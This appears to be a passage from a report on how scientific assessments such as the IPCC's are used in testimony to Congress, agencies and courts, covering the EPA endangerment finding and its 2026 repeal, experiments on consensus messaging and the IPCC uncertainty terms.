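Each of the IPCC's six main assessments contains a short statement on attribution, the question of whether people have caused the warming.

| Year | The IPCC's conclusion | Probability attached |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming broadly fits the models but is also about as large as natural variability; unequivocal detection is unlikely for a decade or more | none |
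| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" on global climate | none |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | over 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to be the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century | 95–100% |
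| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | stated as fact |

The probabilities in the last column do not all refer to the same claim, though witnesses often present them as one probability rising towards certainty. The 2001, 2007 and 2013 statements are about the cause of more than half of the recent warming, while the 2021 statement is only about whether humans have warmed the planet at all, which is easier to establish. The 2021 report addressed the human share separately, with a best estimate of 1.07°C of human-caused warming since the late nineteenth century, practically all of the warming that scientists had measured.

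Hansen said in 1988 that he had detected the greenhouse effect. The IPCC first agreed to a weak version of this claim in 1995, and late edits to the chapter supporting it led to a bitter dispute in 1996. The panel did not call greenhouse gases the likely main cause of warming until 2001. A legislator who trusted Hansen would therefore have reached the right answer seven to thirteen years before one who waited for the panel. That delay mattered, but a legislator in 1988 had no good way to tell Hansen from an equally confident scientist who was wrong, and the specialists best placed to judge were telling the journal Science that he had gone too far.

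The 1990 report gave witnesses more support than its statement on detection suggests. It stated with certainty that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect and would warm the surface further. This was enough for a senator willing to act on a prediction, as the Senate had done on ozone in 1987. Opponents of emission cuts preferred to quote the passage about natural variability.

### Three House hearings

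On 8 February 2007, six days after the IPCC released its summary of the physical science, the House science committee held a hearing on it. Democrats had just won control of the House, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi testified first. Four of the report's authors followed: Richard Alley, Gerald Meehl, Kevin Trenberth and Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired it. They presented the finding that greenhouse gases were very likely the main cause of recent warming and explained how the authors had reached it. At the release in Paris, Solomon had refused to tell reporters what governments should do, because she did not think this was her role as a scientist.

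No scientist on the panel disagreed with the report, so any challenge had to come from members of Congress. Dana Rohrabacher, who had chaired the 1995 ozone hearing, asked what had caused the warm periods of the distant past and suggested it might have been dinosaur flatulence. The witnesses could easily answer that. But they had all helped write the report, so the hearing showed little about how well the report stands up to criticism.

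By the hearing of 29 May 2014, Republicans controlled the committee, and its chair, Lamar Smith of Texas, had made the IPCC's procedures the subject. He suggested that the IPCC had designed its report to alarm people and justify policies that the administration had already chosen. Three of the four witnesses were critical. Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, had led a chapter of the latest report but withdrew from the team writing its summary, which he considered too alarmist. He argued that the IPCC's member governments had asked for a report on risks, and that the people who volunteered to write it were eager to oblige. Daniel Botkin, an ecologist, accepted that the world was warming but objected to what he saw as apocalyptic language. Roger Pielke Sr., a meteorologist, thought the IPCC paid too much attention to carbon dioxide and too little to other human influences,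 such as changes in land use.

Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton University, who had testified alongside Hansen in 1988 and had led another chapter of the new report, defended the process. He described the rounds of outside review, in which authors must respond to every comment, and the authors' role at the meeting where governments approve the summary. Robert Watson had defended the ozone assessments similarly in 1995. This defense answers the charge that a few activists wrote the report, but it works less well against Tol, who had been through the process and left one part of it, because a participant's criticism does more damage than the same criticism from an outsider. Still, Tol's complaint was about emphasis in a summary of climate impacts, and nobody on the panel offered a rival explanation for most of the warming.

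Smith's hearing of 29 March 2017, on "assumptions, policy implications, and the scientific method", again had three critics and one defender. The critics were the climate scientists John Christy and Judith Curry and the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. The defender, Michael Mann, a climate scientist then at Penn State, complained that he was the only witness in the scientific mainstream. He cited the IPCC, the National Academy of Sciences and the academies of other countries to show the committee how many experts agreed with him. When he read out an unflattering passage about Smith from a news story in Science, the chairman replied that Science was not an objective magazine.

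All three critics started from the IPCC but used it differently. Curry criticized its method, arguing that a formal process for building consensus entrenches theories too early and makes scientists too confident in them. Christy compared climate models with satellite measurements of the tropical atmosphere, which showed much less warming. He supported this with a graph from the supplementary material of the IPCC's 2013 report, where he said the result had been buried. Pielke accepted that human-caused climate change was real and posed serious risks, but he quoted the IPCC against people on Mann's side who linked disasters to climate change, since the panel had found little evidence of long-term increases in hurricanes, floods or droughts.

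Pielke's use of the report is the best evidence in any of these hearings that the IPCC carried weight. He wanted to correct environmentalists, and the strongest authority he could find was the panel they usually cite. Christy's graph supports the same conclusion, though he relied on the IPCC more grudgingly. In 1995 two members of Congress were unaware that the ozone assessments existed. By 2017 a witness who wanted to dispute mainstream climate science before a friendly chairman still felt the need to argue from an IPCC figure. But it is hard to name a member who changed sides because of any of the three hearings. Each time, the majority chose the topic and most of the witnesses, and the balance of witnesses matched its views.

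### Reliance by the White House, the EPA and the courts

Officials and judges have tested the assessments more strictly than Congress has. In May 2001, President George W. Bush's staff were reviewing climate policy after he had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on emissions. They asked the National Academy of Sciences which parts of the science were certain and which were not, and whether the IPCC's summaries differed in substance from the full reports. The academy appointed eleven scientists, including Hansen; F. Sherwood Rowland, who helped develop the ozone theory; and Richard Lindzen, a prominent critic of climate models.

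The committee took about a month. In *Climate Change Science* (2001), it judged that the IPCC's statement on the cause of recent warming accurately reflected scientific opinion, but added that natural variability might account for a significant part of the change. It also found that the summary for policymakers emphasized uncertainty less, and causes for concern more, than the full report did. The check was fairly independent, since it came from a national body whose client would have welcomed a different answer. Lindzen protested in the Wall Street Journal that the press had made the committee sound more unanimous than it was. Bush quoted the findings in a speech in June, but he emphasized the uncertainties and kept his position on Kyoto.

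Both sides then used the academy's report in court. In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because the academy had said that nobody could unequivocally establish the link between warming and human activity. Massachusetts and other states sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Justice Stevens's majority opinion drew on the IPCC and the academy to describe the harm from warming, while Justice Scalia's dissent quoted the academy's caveats. The majority ruled that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that the agency could decline to act only for reasons grounded in that law.

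The law requires the EPA to set standards for vehicle emissions that contribute to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In December 2009 the agency concluded that six greenhouse gases met this test, a decision lawyers call the endangerment finding. The EPA relied mainly on assessments by the IPCC, the US government's climate research programme and the National Research Council, which is part of the academies, rather than reviewing thousands of papers itself. It reasoned that these reports had already been through more review than it could organise alone.

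Industry groups and several states challenged the finding in the federal appeals court in Washington. They argued that the EPA had handed over its judgement to outside bodies, including the IPCC, and they pointed to mistakes in the IPCC's 2007 report. In June 2012 the court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA*. The judges called the first "little more than a semantic trick", since the agency had read the evidence and made the decision itself. They wrote that an agency "is not required to re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it takes up a scientific question. They also accepted that a few isolated errors did not undermine the EPA's conclusion.

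This ruling gave the IPCC's work a kind of weight that no hearing had given it. A company could no longer win by bringing one credentialed scientist who disagreed, because the judges were deciding whether the agency had acted reasonably in trusting the assessments, and a dissenting witness does little to show that it had not. In 2013 the Supreme Court declined to review the finding.

The International Court of Justice went further in its non-binding advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on states' obligations under international law regarding climate change. Before the oral hearings, the judges met a group of IPCC authors who explained the science. In their unanimous opinion, the judges described the panel's reports as the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change, and said that the participating states agreed. Those states included major oil exporters and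 small islands, which disagreed about nearly everything else, but none of them brought a scientific dispute for the judges to settle. The agreement owes much to the IPCC's rule that governments approve each line of its summaries, which makes it awkward for a state to contest in court a sentence that its own delegates have accepted.

### Five chosen authors

Six days after the opinion, the US Department of Energy published a rival review, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had picked its five authors. Two of them, Christy and Curry, were among the three critics from the 2017 hearing. The others were the physicist Steven Koonin, the economist Ross McKitrick and the meteorologist Roy Spencer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*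 (2026), Wright appointed the group shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment.

"A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate" accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. It argued that climate models tend to exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, that extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow, and that warming would probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe. It also concluded that American emission cuts would have an undetectably small effect on the global climate. Some of these points have a basis in the literature, and the IPCC has acknowledged that some recent models simulate too much warming. On the day the review was released, the EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding. The agency's main argument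 was legal, but it also relied on the review to argue, as an alternative, that the science had become too uncertain.

More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University, responded to the review in September with over 400 pages of comments. They went through it chapter by chapter and documented selective quotation, misread papers and missing evidence. On crops, for example, they replied that the benefit of extra carbon dioxide must be weighed against losses from heat and drought. They concluded that the review was not fit to inform policy. The group was self-selected and set out to criticise, so its document is a rebuttal, not an assessment. It is useful because it is detailed enough for readers to look up each quotation and see who is right.

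The National Academies' reply of 17 September carried more authority. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) describes the 135-page report as the most powerful critique the EPA received. A committee chaired by the biologist Shirley Tilghman found that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for harm had since grown stronger. The academies had started and paid for the study themselves, on a fast schedule, so that it would arrive before the comment period closed. Opponents used the timing against it, and the Republican chair of the House oversight committee began an inquiry into whether the study was partisan. The report would have been stronger evidence of independence if the administration had requested it, as Bush's staff requested one in 2001.

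The weakest point of the Energy Department's review was its procedure. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires outside advisers to the government to meet openly, publish their records and have a fair balance of views. The department argued that its group was exempt. By December, government lawyers had stopped contesting the claim that the department had broken transparency rules (E&E News, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that on 30 January 2026 Judge William Young declared that the group, which Wright had already disbanded, "was a Federal Advisory Committee". Young dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside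 the Energy Department had violated the act, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

Critics of the IPCC had attacked its procedures in 2014, and defenders of the consensus now did the same to the critics' five-author review. In comments that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office has posted, objections to the review's procedure come before objections to its content. This strategy is effective in court because a judge can tell whether meetings were open much more easily than whether a climate model is sound. To show that the five authors were wrong about the climate, however, one needs the academies' report and the scientists' line-by-line comments.

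### The repeal

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. It announced the decision on 12 February 2026 and six days later published the final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), which also abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. But the agency dropped the scientific argument. Guillén and Chemnick point to a footnote in which the EPA says that, given some commenters' concerns, it is not relying on the Energy Department's group or its report. The EPA now calls the issue one of "statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis". It argues that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, and that cutting vehicle emissions would be costly and futile.

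One could read this retreat as a victory for the assessments. The government had commissioned a favorable report, then decided not to defend it in court. Environmental lawyers had warned that the EPA would be vulnerable if it ignored the academies, and the footnote suggests that the agency took the warning seriously. On this reading, the policy still ended, but the assessments led the government to drop one of its reasons for ending it.

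A less flattering explanation is that the EPA preferred the legal argument from the start because it offers the administration a more lasting result. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program observes that if courts accept that the agency lacks authority over greenhouse gases, no future administration could regulate them under the act, however strong the science. A repeal based on doubtful science would last only until the next president's EPA reviewed the evidence. The lawsuit over the working group also gave officials a reason to drop the report, unrelated to its quality. All of these factors probably mattered, but the records made public so far do not show how much each one did.

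According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), the repeal still depends on a scientific conclusion that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter. The EPA calculates that these emissions would raise global temperatures by only a tiny fraction of a degree. That calculation requires the agency to accept that emissions raise temperatures, which is the central finding of the assessments. The remaining dispute is about how small a contribution the law allows an agency to ignore, which no panel of scientists can settle.

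Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) counts 17 health and environmental organisations in the first suit against the repeal, and 24 states, a group of young people and an electric vehicle association have filed their own. In April some of the challengers also petitioned the EPA to reconsider, because it had carried out technical analyses for the final rule after public comment closed. The repeal remains in effect for now, and the case has moved slowly before the same appeals court that upheld the finding in 2012. A guest post on a blog that supports the repeal, Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), complained in August that six months after filing there was still no schedule for written arguments on the merits. Earthjustice's *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026),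 published in September by a law group that represents some of the challengers, describes the EPA as moving on to standards for power plants while the litigation continues.

### The United States and the IPCC

On 7 January 2026 President Trump also signed a memorandum, the White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), that lists the IPCC among 66 bodies the country is to leave. The IPCC has no procedure for leaving, since any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so in practice withdrawal means not taking part and not paying. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American exit reports that this had already begun in March 2025, when US officials missed a plenary meeting for the first time since 1988 and NASA ended its contract for the staff who supported one of the three working groups.

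American scientists are still contributing to the IPCC. The US government nominated no authors for the next assessment, but universities and other bodies did, and 55 authors from US institutions are working on the main reports. Philanthropists and a university alliance are helping with their travel. These scientists will supply a good deal of the expertise behind the reports, but the United States will have no say when governments approve the summaries. A future American witness will be able to cite the reports as the work of leading American scientists but no longer as text the US government has accepted, and a hostile member of Congress will be quick to point this out.

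Money is a more immediate problem. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, some $67 million, but gave nothing in 2025. When Trump's first administration cut payments in 2017, other countries made up the difference, but this time their contributions have been falling too. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 could not agree on a budget for the rest of the assessment cycle, which left the panel with a "serious funding crisis".

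The United States caused only some of the problems in Addis Ababa. Governments also failed, for the sixth time, to agree on when the next reports should appear. Some want all three before a formal review of the Paris Agreement at the end of 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on impacts and on emission cuts to come later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four remaining options, under which the last report would arrive between September 2028 and July 2029. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session, and the secretariat asked delegates to keep 1–3 December free to continue it online. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) covers a November open letter in which scientists working on the reports warned about funding and the timetable.

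A government that rejects an assessor's conclusions can thus also dismiss the experts writing its own national assessment, hire others, stop funding the international one and move the argument to questions on which scientists have no special standing. The Trump administration has done all of these. It has had much less success in getting others to treat the science as unsettled. The academies, the states that are suing and the judges in The Hague all continued to rely on the assessments. Witnesses will still be able to cite the IPCC's conclusions up to 2021 whatever the US government does, but those conclusions will become increasingly dated if governments cannot agree to fund and schedule the next report.

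## Whether expert agreement persuades: citation counts and experiments

The ozone and climate cases suggest that an assessment gives testimony weight with agencies, judges and even some opponents, but seldom changes a hostile legislator's mind. That impression comes from a few famous hearings, which may not be typical. Political scientists have studied this on a larger scale by counting who testifies, what positions people take and which research the committees cite. These counts cover real legislators but cannot separate the effect of research from other influences on them. Psychologists have run experiments in which only some participants learn how much experts agree. This method can isolate the effect of that information, but most of the experiments tested members of the public.

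### What witnesses bring to a committee

Ban and colleagues measured both who testifies and how analytical their testimony is. They took House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 and calculated the share of each witness's words that came from a list of terms linked to reasoning and information. Government officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups scored lowest. The gap is modest, with an official using about 32 more of these terms than a private citizen in an average appearance of roughly 1,900 words. A word count also doesn't distinguish sound analysis from confident mistakes, so the result shows that researchers use more analytical language, but not that committees learn more from them.

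Party politics affects who gets invited. When different parties hold the House and the White House, officials' share of witnesses at legislative hearings falls by 2.6 percentage points. Researchers' share rises by about two points, a large increase for a group that averages 9.3%. The drop in officials is concentrated in subjects that the president emphasises in State of the Union speeches. Ban and colleagues think that the majority wants less advice from people who work for an opposing president and looks for substitutes. Committees may therefore invite a scientist because of divided government rather than any new interest in the science.

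These figures classify witnesses by employer, so they cannot show whether the researchers who testify represent opinion in their fields. Xinsheng Liu and colleagues measured opinion directly for climate change, coding 1,350 testimonies from hearings between 1969 and 2007. In 86% of the testimonies where scientists took a position on whether the world was warming, they said it was. In a summary from Liu's university, Texas A&M, the researchers conclude that Congress had heard the consensus and that the sources of controversy "must lie elsewhere", for example in business interests and party ideology.

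They are probably right, but the count does not prove it. Fourteen per cent is more doubt than the specialist literature contained by the end of the period, although some of it dates from years when doubt was reasonable. Members also attend only particular hearings, so the testimony they hear may differ from the 39-year average. And the count covers only what witnesses told Congress, so it does not show what members believed.

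In *Where Does Political Polarization Come From?*, Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld (2013) coded the content of climate hearings to find the points on which speakers disagreed. Speakers increasingly agreed on the science, contrary to the impression given by the news media. They disagreed over which policy instrument to use and how much regulating carbon dioxide would cost the economy. In related work on hearings from 2005 to 2008, Fisher's group found that speakers were polarised in the first two years and much closer together in the last two.

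Democrats took control of Congress in January 2007 and began choosing most of the witnesses, so the IPCC's 2007 report may not explain this change. Choosing different witnesses could make the testimony look more united even if nobody had changed their mind. Critics returned at the hearings of 2014 and 2017, which suggests that the agreement depended heavily on who chose the witnesses.

Later studies support the finding that the main disagreement is about policy. Fisher, Galli Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Polarizing Climate Politics in America*, added interviews with the most influential people in federal climate policy and again found the sharpest division over the policy instrument and the role of the federal government. Leifeld and Fisher (2025), in *Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, followed the debate in Congress and in the media of four swing states from 2013 to 2017. According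 to a summary by American University (2025), domestic political events, such as elections and fights over policy, did most to widen the divide. Ignorance of the science does not easily explain this pattern, because people do not forget what scientists think when an election approaches.

### Which research the parties cite

In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) examined citations instead of speeches. They collected 49,345 congressional committee documents (reports since 1995 and hearing records since 2001) and matched the research papers cited in them to a database of 122 million publications. They did the same for 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. The share of the documents that cited at least one paper rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020.

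Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite research as right-leaning ones. To better test whether party control caused the difference between committees, Furnas and colleagues followed 80 committees through 13 Congresses. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, its documents contained an average of 196 more citations in the following two-year term.

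This is good evidence that party control changes how much research gets into the record, but not that research changed what either party wanted. A new chair picks new subjects and witnesses, and many of the extra citations may come from the witnesses' prepared statements, which are included in the records. The researchers considered whether Republicans simply use other kinds of evidence. A preliminary check found no sign that Republicans relied more on witnesses from outside research, but they may use sources that the data do not capture.

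The two parties also cite different papers. Only 5–6% of the papers in the sample were cited by both, compared with the 12–13% the researchers would have expected if party made no difference. Papers cited only once, as most were, cannot overlap, so the researchers repeated the test on papers that congressional documents cited at least twice. Both parties had cited 31% of these, compared with an expected 59%.

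Two think-tank reports on the minimum wage cited almost entirely different research. The left-leaning Urban Institute cited studies of how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited studies of lost jobs. Of the 62 papers cited, only one appeared in both reports. Each report could describe its own papers accurately and still leave a legislator with only part of the evidence, which a consensus assessment is supposed to prevent.

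*Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that both parties had cited 6.7% of the papers studied, against an expected 14.1%. These papers were more prominent than those cited by only one side. They were also older, which fits the idea that both parties take up a finding once the evidence for it has built up. Think-tank publications that cited them later received 37% more citations in other policy documents, and 65% more if the think tank was right-leaning. This is only a correlation, since a careful report may both cite well-known papers and attract readers for other reasons. Shared citations were sparse on environmental governance, and in computer science they reached only 20–25% of the expected rate, so a witness on AI can cite little research that both parties already use.

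Neither study provides much evidence about assessments, because both counted research papers. A member who relied on an IPCC summary and cited no papers might not appear in the data. The best evidence on how assessment bodies are regarded comes from Furnas and colleagues, who also surveyed roughly 3,500 congressional staffers, officials, lobbyists, judges and other people close to policy. They asked about the National Academies, which wrote the climate reports of 2001 and 2025. On matters of public policy, 61% of the Democrats but only 23% of the Republicans rated the academies "very trustworthy". The gap is narrower for scientists in general, whom 96% of the Democrats and 64% of the Republicans trusted at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. A witness who cites an academy report to Republican staff therefore starts at a disadvantage, though most of them are still willing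 to listen.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Many experiments on expert agreement test the gateway belief model. Most people cannot judge climate science for themselves, so they treat agreement among scientists as a sign that the evidence is strong. Under this model, people who learn that scientists agree more than they had thought become surer that humans are warming the planet, then more worried, and then more willing to support action.

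*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports a trial with 10,527 people recruited online. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read both that statement and one saying that 88% of scientists consider climate change a crisis. A control group read neither.

The researchers measured the effects as Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. These are the effects of the 97% message:

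| Outcome | Effect ($d$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

If the answers are roughly normally distributed, the chance that a random person who read the message scores higher than a random person who did not is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That chance is 63% for perceived agreement and between 50 and 51% for support for public action.

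Earlier experiments show the same pattern. The trial's report cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. The pooled effects were 0.56 on perceived agreement and 0.09–0.12 on personal beliefs and worry. One of the meta-analyses, which also covered other kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for policy.

Defenders of the gateway model can reply that an effect at the end of a causal chain should be small. Suppose a message raises perceived agreement by $a$ standard deviations, each unit of perceived agreement raises belief by $b$, and each unit of belief raises support by $c$. The effect on support is then $abc$. In the trial, $a$ was 0.47 and belief in human causation rose by 0.10, so $b$ was about 0.2. Even if $c$ were as high as 0.5, support would rise by only 0.05. The trial was too small to distinguish that from zero, and it did not measure beliefs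 beforehand, which a proper test of the chain requires. Still, a single message looks unlikely to have an effect much above 0.08.

Rode et al. (2021) describe the evidence for the model as mixed. They note that studies that question the same people before and after a message support the model directly, while studies that compare separate groups test it only indirectly. But people who are asked the same question twice can often guess what the researcher hopes to see, so the direct support may be partly an artefact.

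A more basic objection is that misjudging what scientists think was never the obstacle to persuading people. Researchers at Yale Law School's Cultural Cognition Project found that Republicans and Democrats give much the same answer when asked what climate scientists believe. The parties split when asked what they themselves believe, because that question has become one of identity. On this view, a legislator who votes against emission cuts may already know what the IPCC has concluded.

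The 27-country trial gives this objection some support. Before reading anything, participants estimated the agreement among scientists at 85% on average, so most already had the right general idea. But they were unusually well educated, with two-thirds holding a degree. Right-leaning participants also started with lower estimates than left-leaning ones, which would not happen if everyone knew what scientists think.

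Critics have also warned that such messages can provoke resistance and push sceptics further away. Some past studies found smaller effects among conservatives, others found similar or larger effects, and at least one found that the message backfired. The trial found no backfire. Right-leaning people and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others because their initial estimates were further off. When people started from the same estimate, however, those on the left were likely to move more than those on the right. Some resistance therefore exists, but it seems to reduce the correction rather than reverse it.

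For testimony, a consensus statement's effect on perceived agreement may matter more than its effect on policy views. An audience can accept a finding as established without supporting any particular law, as the judges in the 2012 endangerment case could. Passing a law in Congress also requires support for the policy, and the experiment suggests that such a statement does very little to increase that support.

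### One dissenter on the panel

A witness who cites an assessment is rarely the only witness, and others may dispute it. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans to test how people respond to learning that some scientists disagree. Even a small sceptical minority made participants doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. The effect did not depend on their social or economic background.

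Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes near-total agreement unless someone mentions a dispute. But in the 27-country trial, 72% of participants underestimated the agreement on climate change. This is probably because people assume scientists agree about an unfamiliar problem, but have heard about climate sceptics for years. If so, a witness on a new subject could reduce support by announcing that 90% of experts agree, because the audience will notice that 10% do not. There is a hint of this in the trial, where adding that 88% of scientists see a crisis did not increase worry or policy support. The researchers suggest that 88% may have been too low to convince anyone.

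Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested a format closer to that of a hearing. He gave all participants a table showing the exact number of experts on each side of a question. Some also read one comment from each side, and he told them how he had chosen the comments. Since the table already showed how far the experts agreed, the comments should not have changed anyone's estimate of that agreement.

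The first three experiments used film critics, because thousands of their reviews are available with scores. Participants saw critics' ratings of ten unnamed films and estimated each film's overall score. Nearly all the critics had liked five of the films, and they had disagreed about the other five. Participants who also read one glowing and one hostile review distinguished less clearly between the two groups of films. The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, and the largest came from the experiment in which Koehler made participants rate each excerpt so that they could not skip it. In that experiment he also asked how much the critics had agreed in general, and participants who had read the opposing reviews gave answers about one standard deviation lower than those who had seen only the ratings.

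Koehler then used a real panel of leading American economists. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements that the panel had voted on. On one, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Reading a comment from each side made participants perceive less agreement on statements like this one, but made little difference where the economists were divided. It also made participants less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

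Participants thought the agreement was a better basis for policy when the supporting economist's comment came first. Their average rating was 3.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.87 when the dissenter came first. Koehler found no such order effect on his other measures, so this could be a fluke, but it suggests that the order in which a chair calls witnesses at a hearing might matter.

Koehler's participants were reporting what they thought the experts believed, and he avoided subjects on which participants would have strong views. Researchers at Northwestern University have since studied false balance on climate change itself, and report that presenting both sides as equals led people to doubt the scientific consensus (Northwestern University, 2022). *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes experiments in which people gave less weight to those who deny climate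 change after reading a statement that stressed the broader agreement among experts.

These results are compatible because stating the consensus can reduce the distortion without removing it. A scientist facing one opponent therefore probably gains something by quoting an assessment, though some listeners will still think the experts are more divided than they are.

### From the public to a committee

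Experiments on politicians have had mixed results. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret evidence that either fitted or contradicted their attitudes. They tended to misread evidence they disliked, and giving them more of it made the bias worse. Nathan Lee (2022), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, presented established expert findings on three policy debates to state and local policymakers in the United States. These policymakers shifted their views towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

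The two results may differ because the Danish politicians had to interpret the evidence themselves, and so could read it the way they wanted, while Lee's respondents received conclusions that experts had already reached. If so, that is a reason to prefer assessments to collections of individual studies. But the surveys covered different subjects in different countries, so this explanation is a guess.

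In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) observed real decisions. Telling mayors in Brazil about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. That is a large effect for one piece of information, but reminder letters are cheap and no party campaigns against them.

Members of Congress who change their minds at a televised hearing may anger colleagues, donors and voters, a risk that people answering an anonymous survey don't face. In their study of hearing transcripts, Ban and colleagues found that Republicans grandstand more than Democrats and engage less with the substance, especially when the witness comes from a university. Members whose constituents have less education also grandstand more towards researchers. This suggests that much of the questioning is meant for people outside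 the room. Whether a member's questions are hostile or polite is therefore weak evidence of whether the testimony informed them.

Members' staff can also read an assessment before the hearing and explain it in private. In the survey by Furnas and colleagues, people who work in and around government trusted scientists substantially more than ordinary voters of the same party did. An assessment could therefore influence a committee through its staff without anyone mentioning it in public. Citation counts cannot detect this influence, and neither can an experiment in which people read one short message.

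The choice of witnesses is harder to allow for. Koehler gave people accurate totals of expert opinion and one comment from each side. At the 2017 House climate hearing, members heard three critics and one defender, and received no table of opinion across the whole field. The distortion could easily have been larger than in his experiments. But members know which party invited each witness and may ignore the other party's witnesses, in which case two more critics would change very little.

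None of these experiments was about AI. In the 27-country trial, the message had the largest effect on people who had not come across it before, and many legislators are newer to AI than to climate change. An AI assessment might therefore inform them more than another IPCC report would. But the experiments on dissent imply that this advantage would shrink if a second expert witness disagreed, so a witness on AI is probably safest citing the specific findings that all of a panel's members accepted.

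## The uncertainty vocabulary and how readers understand it

Most findings in an IPCC report carry a rating, such as "likely" or "high confidence". The authors agreed on the rating along with the finding, so a witness who leaves it out misreports the panel's conclusion. Listeners who hear the rating may still misunderstand it, because few of them know the fixed numerical range the IPCC assigns to "likely".

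The IPCC wanted shared terms because common words can mean different things in different disciplines and languages, according to the report of a meeting held to revise the rules (IPCC, 2010). The meeting produced the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which sets out the procedure below.

### From evidence to a rating

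An author team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research lead to the same result. The team then rates the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. It must explain both ratings in the chapter, in a "traceable account" that lets a reader check how the team reached them.

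The two judgements put the finding in one of nine cells. The grid below shows what authors may do in each.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |
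| **Low agreement** | Describe evidence and agreement only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible |

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and increases towards the top right of the grid, but two teams can give different levels to findings in the same cell. When authors cannot assign a level, they report the cell's ratings for evidence and agreement instead, for example "limited evidence, high agreement".

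Authors add a likelihood only if they can support a probability, whether from statistics, model runs or a formal survey of expert opinion. For a well-defined event, they should also have high or very high confidence in the finding. The likelihood terms have these meanings:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
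| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
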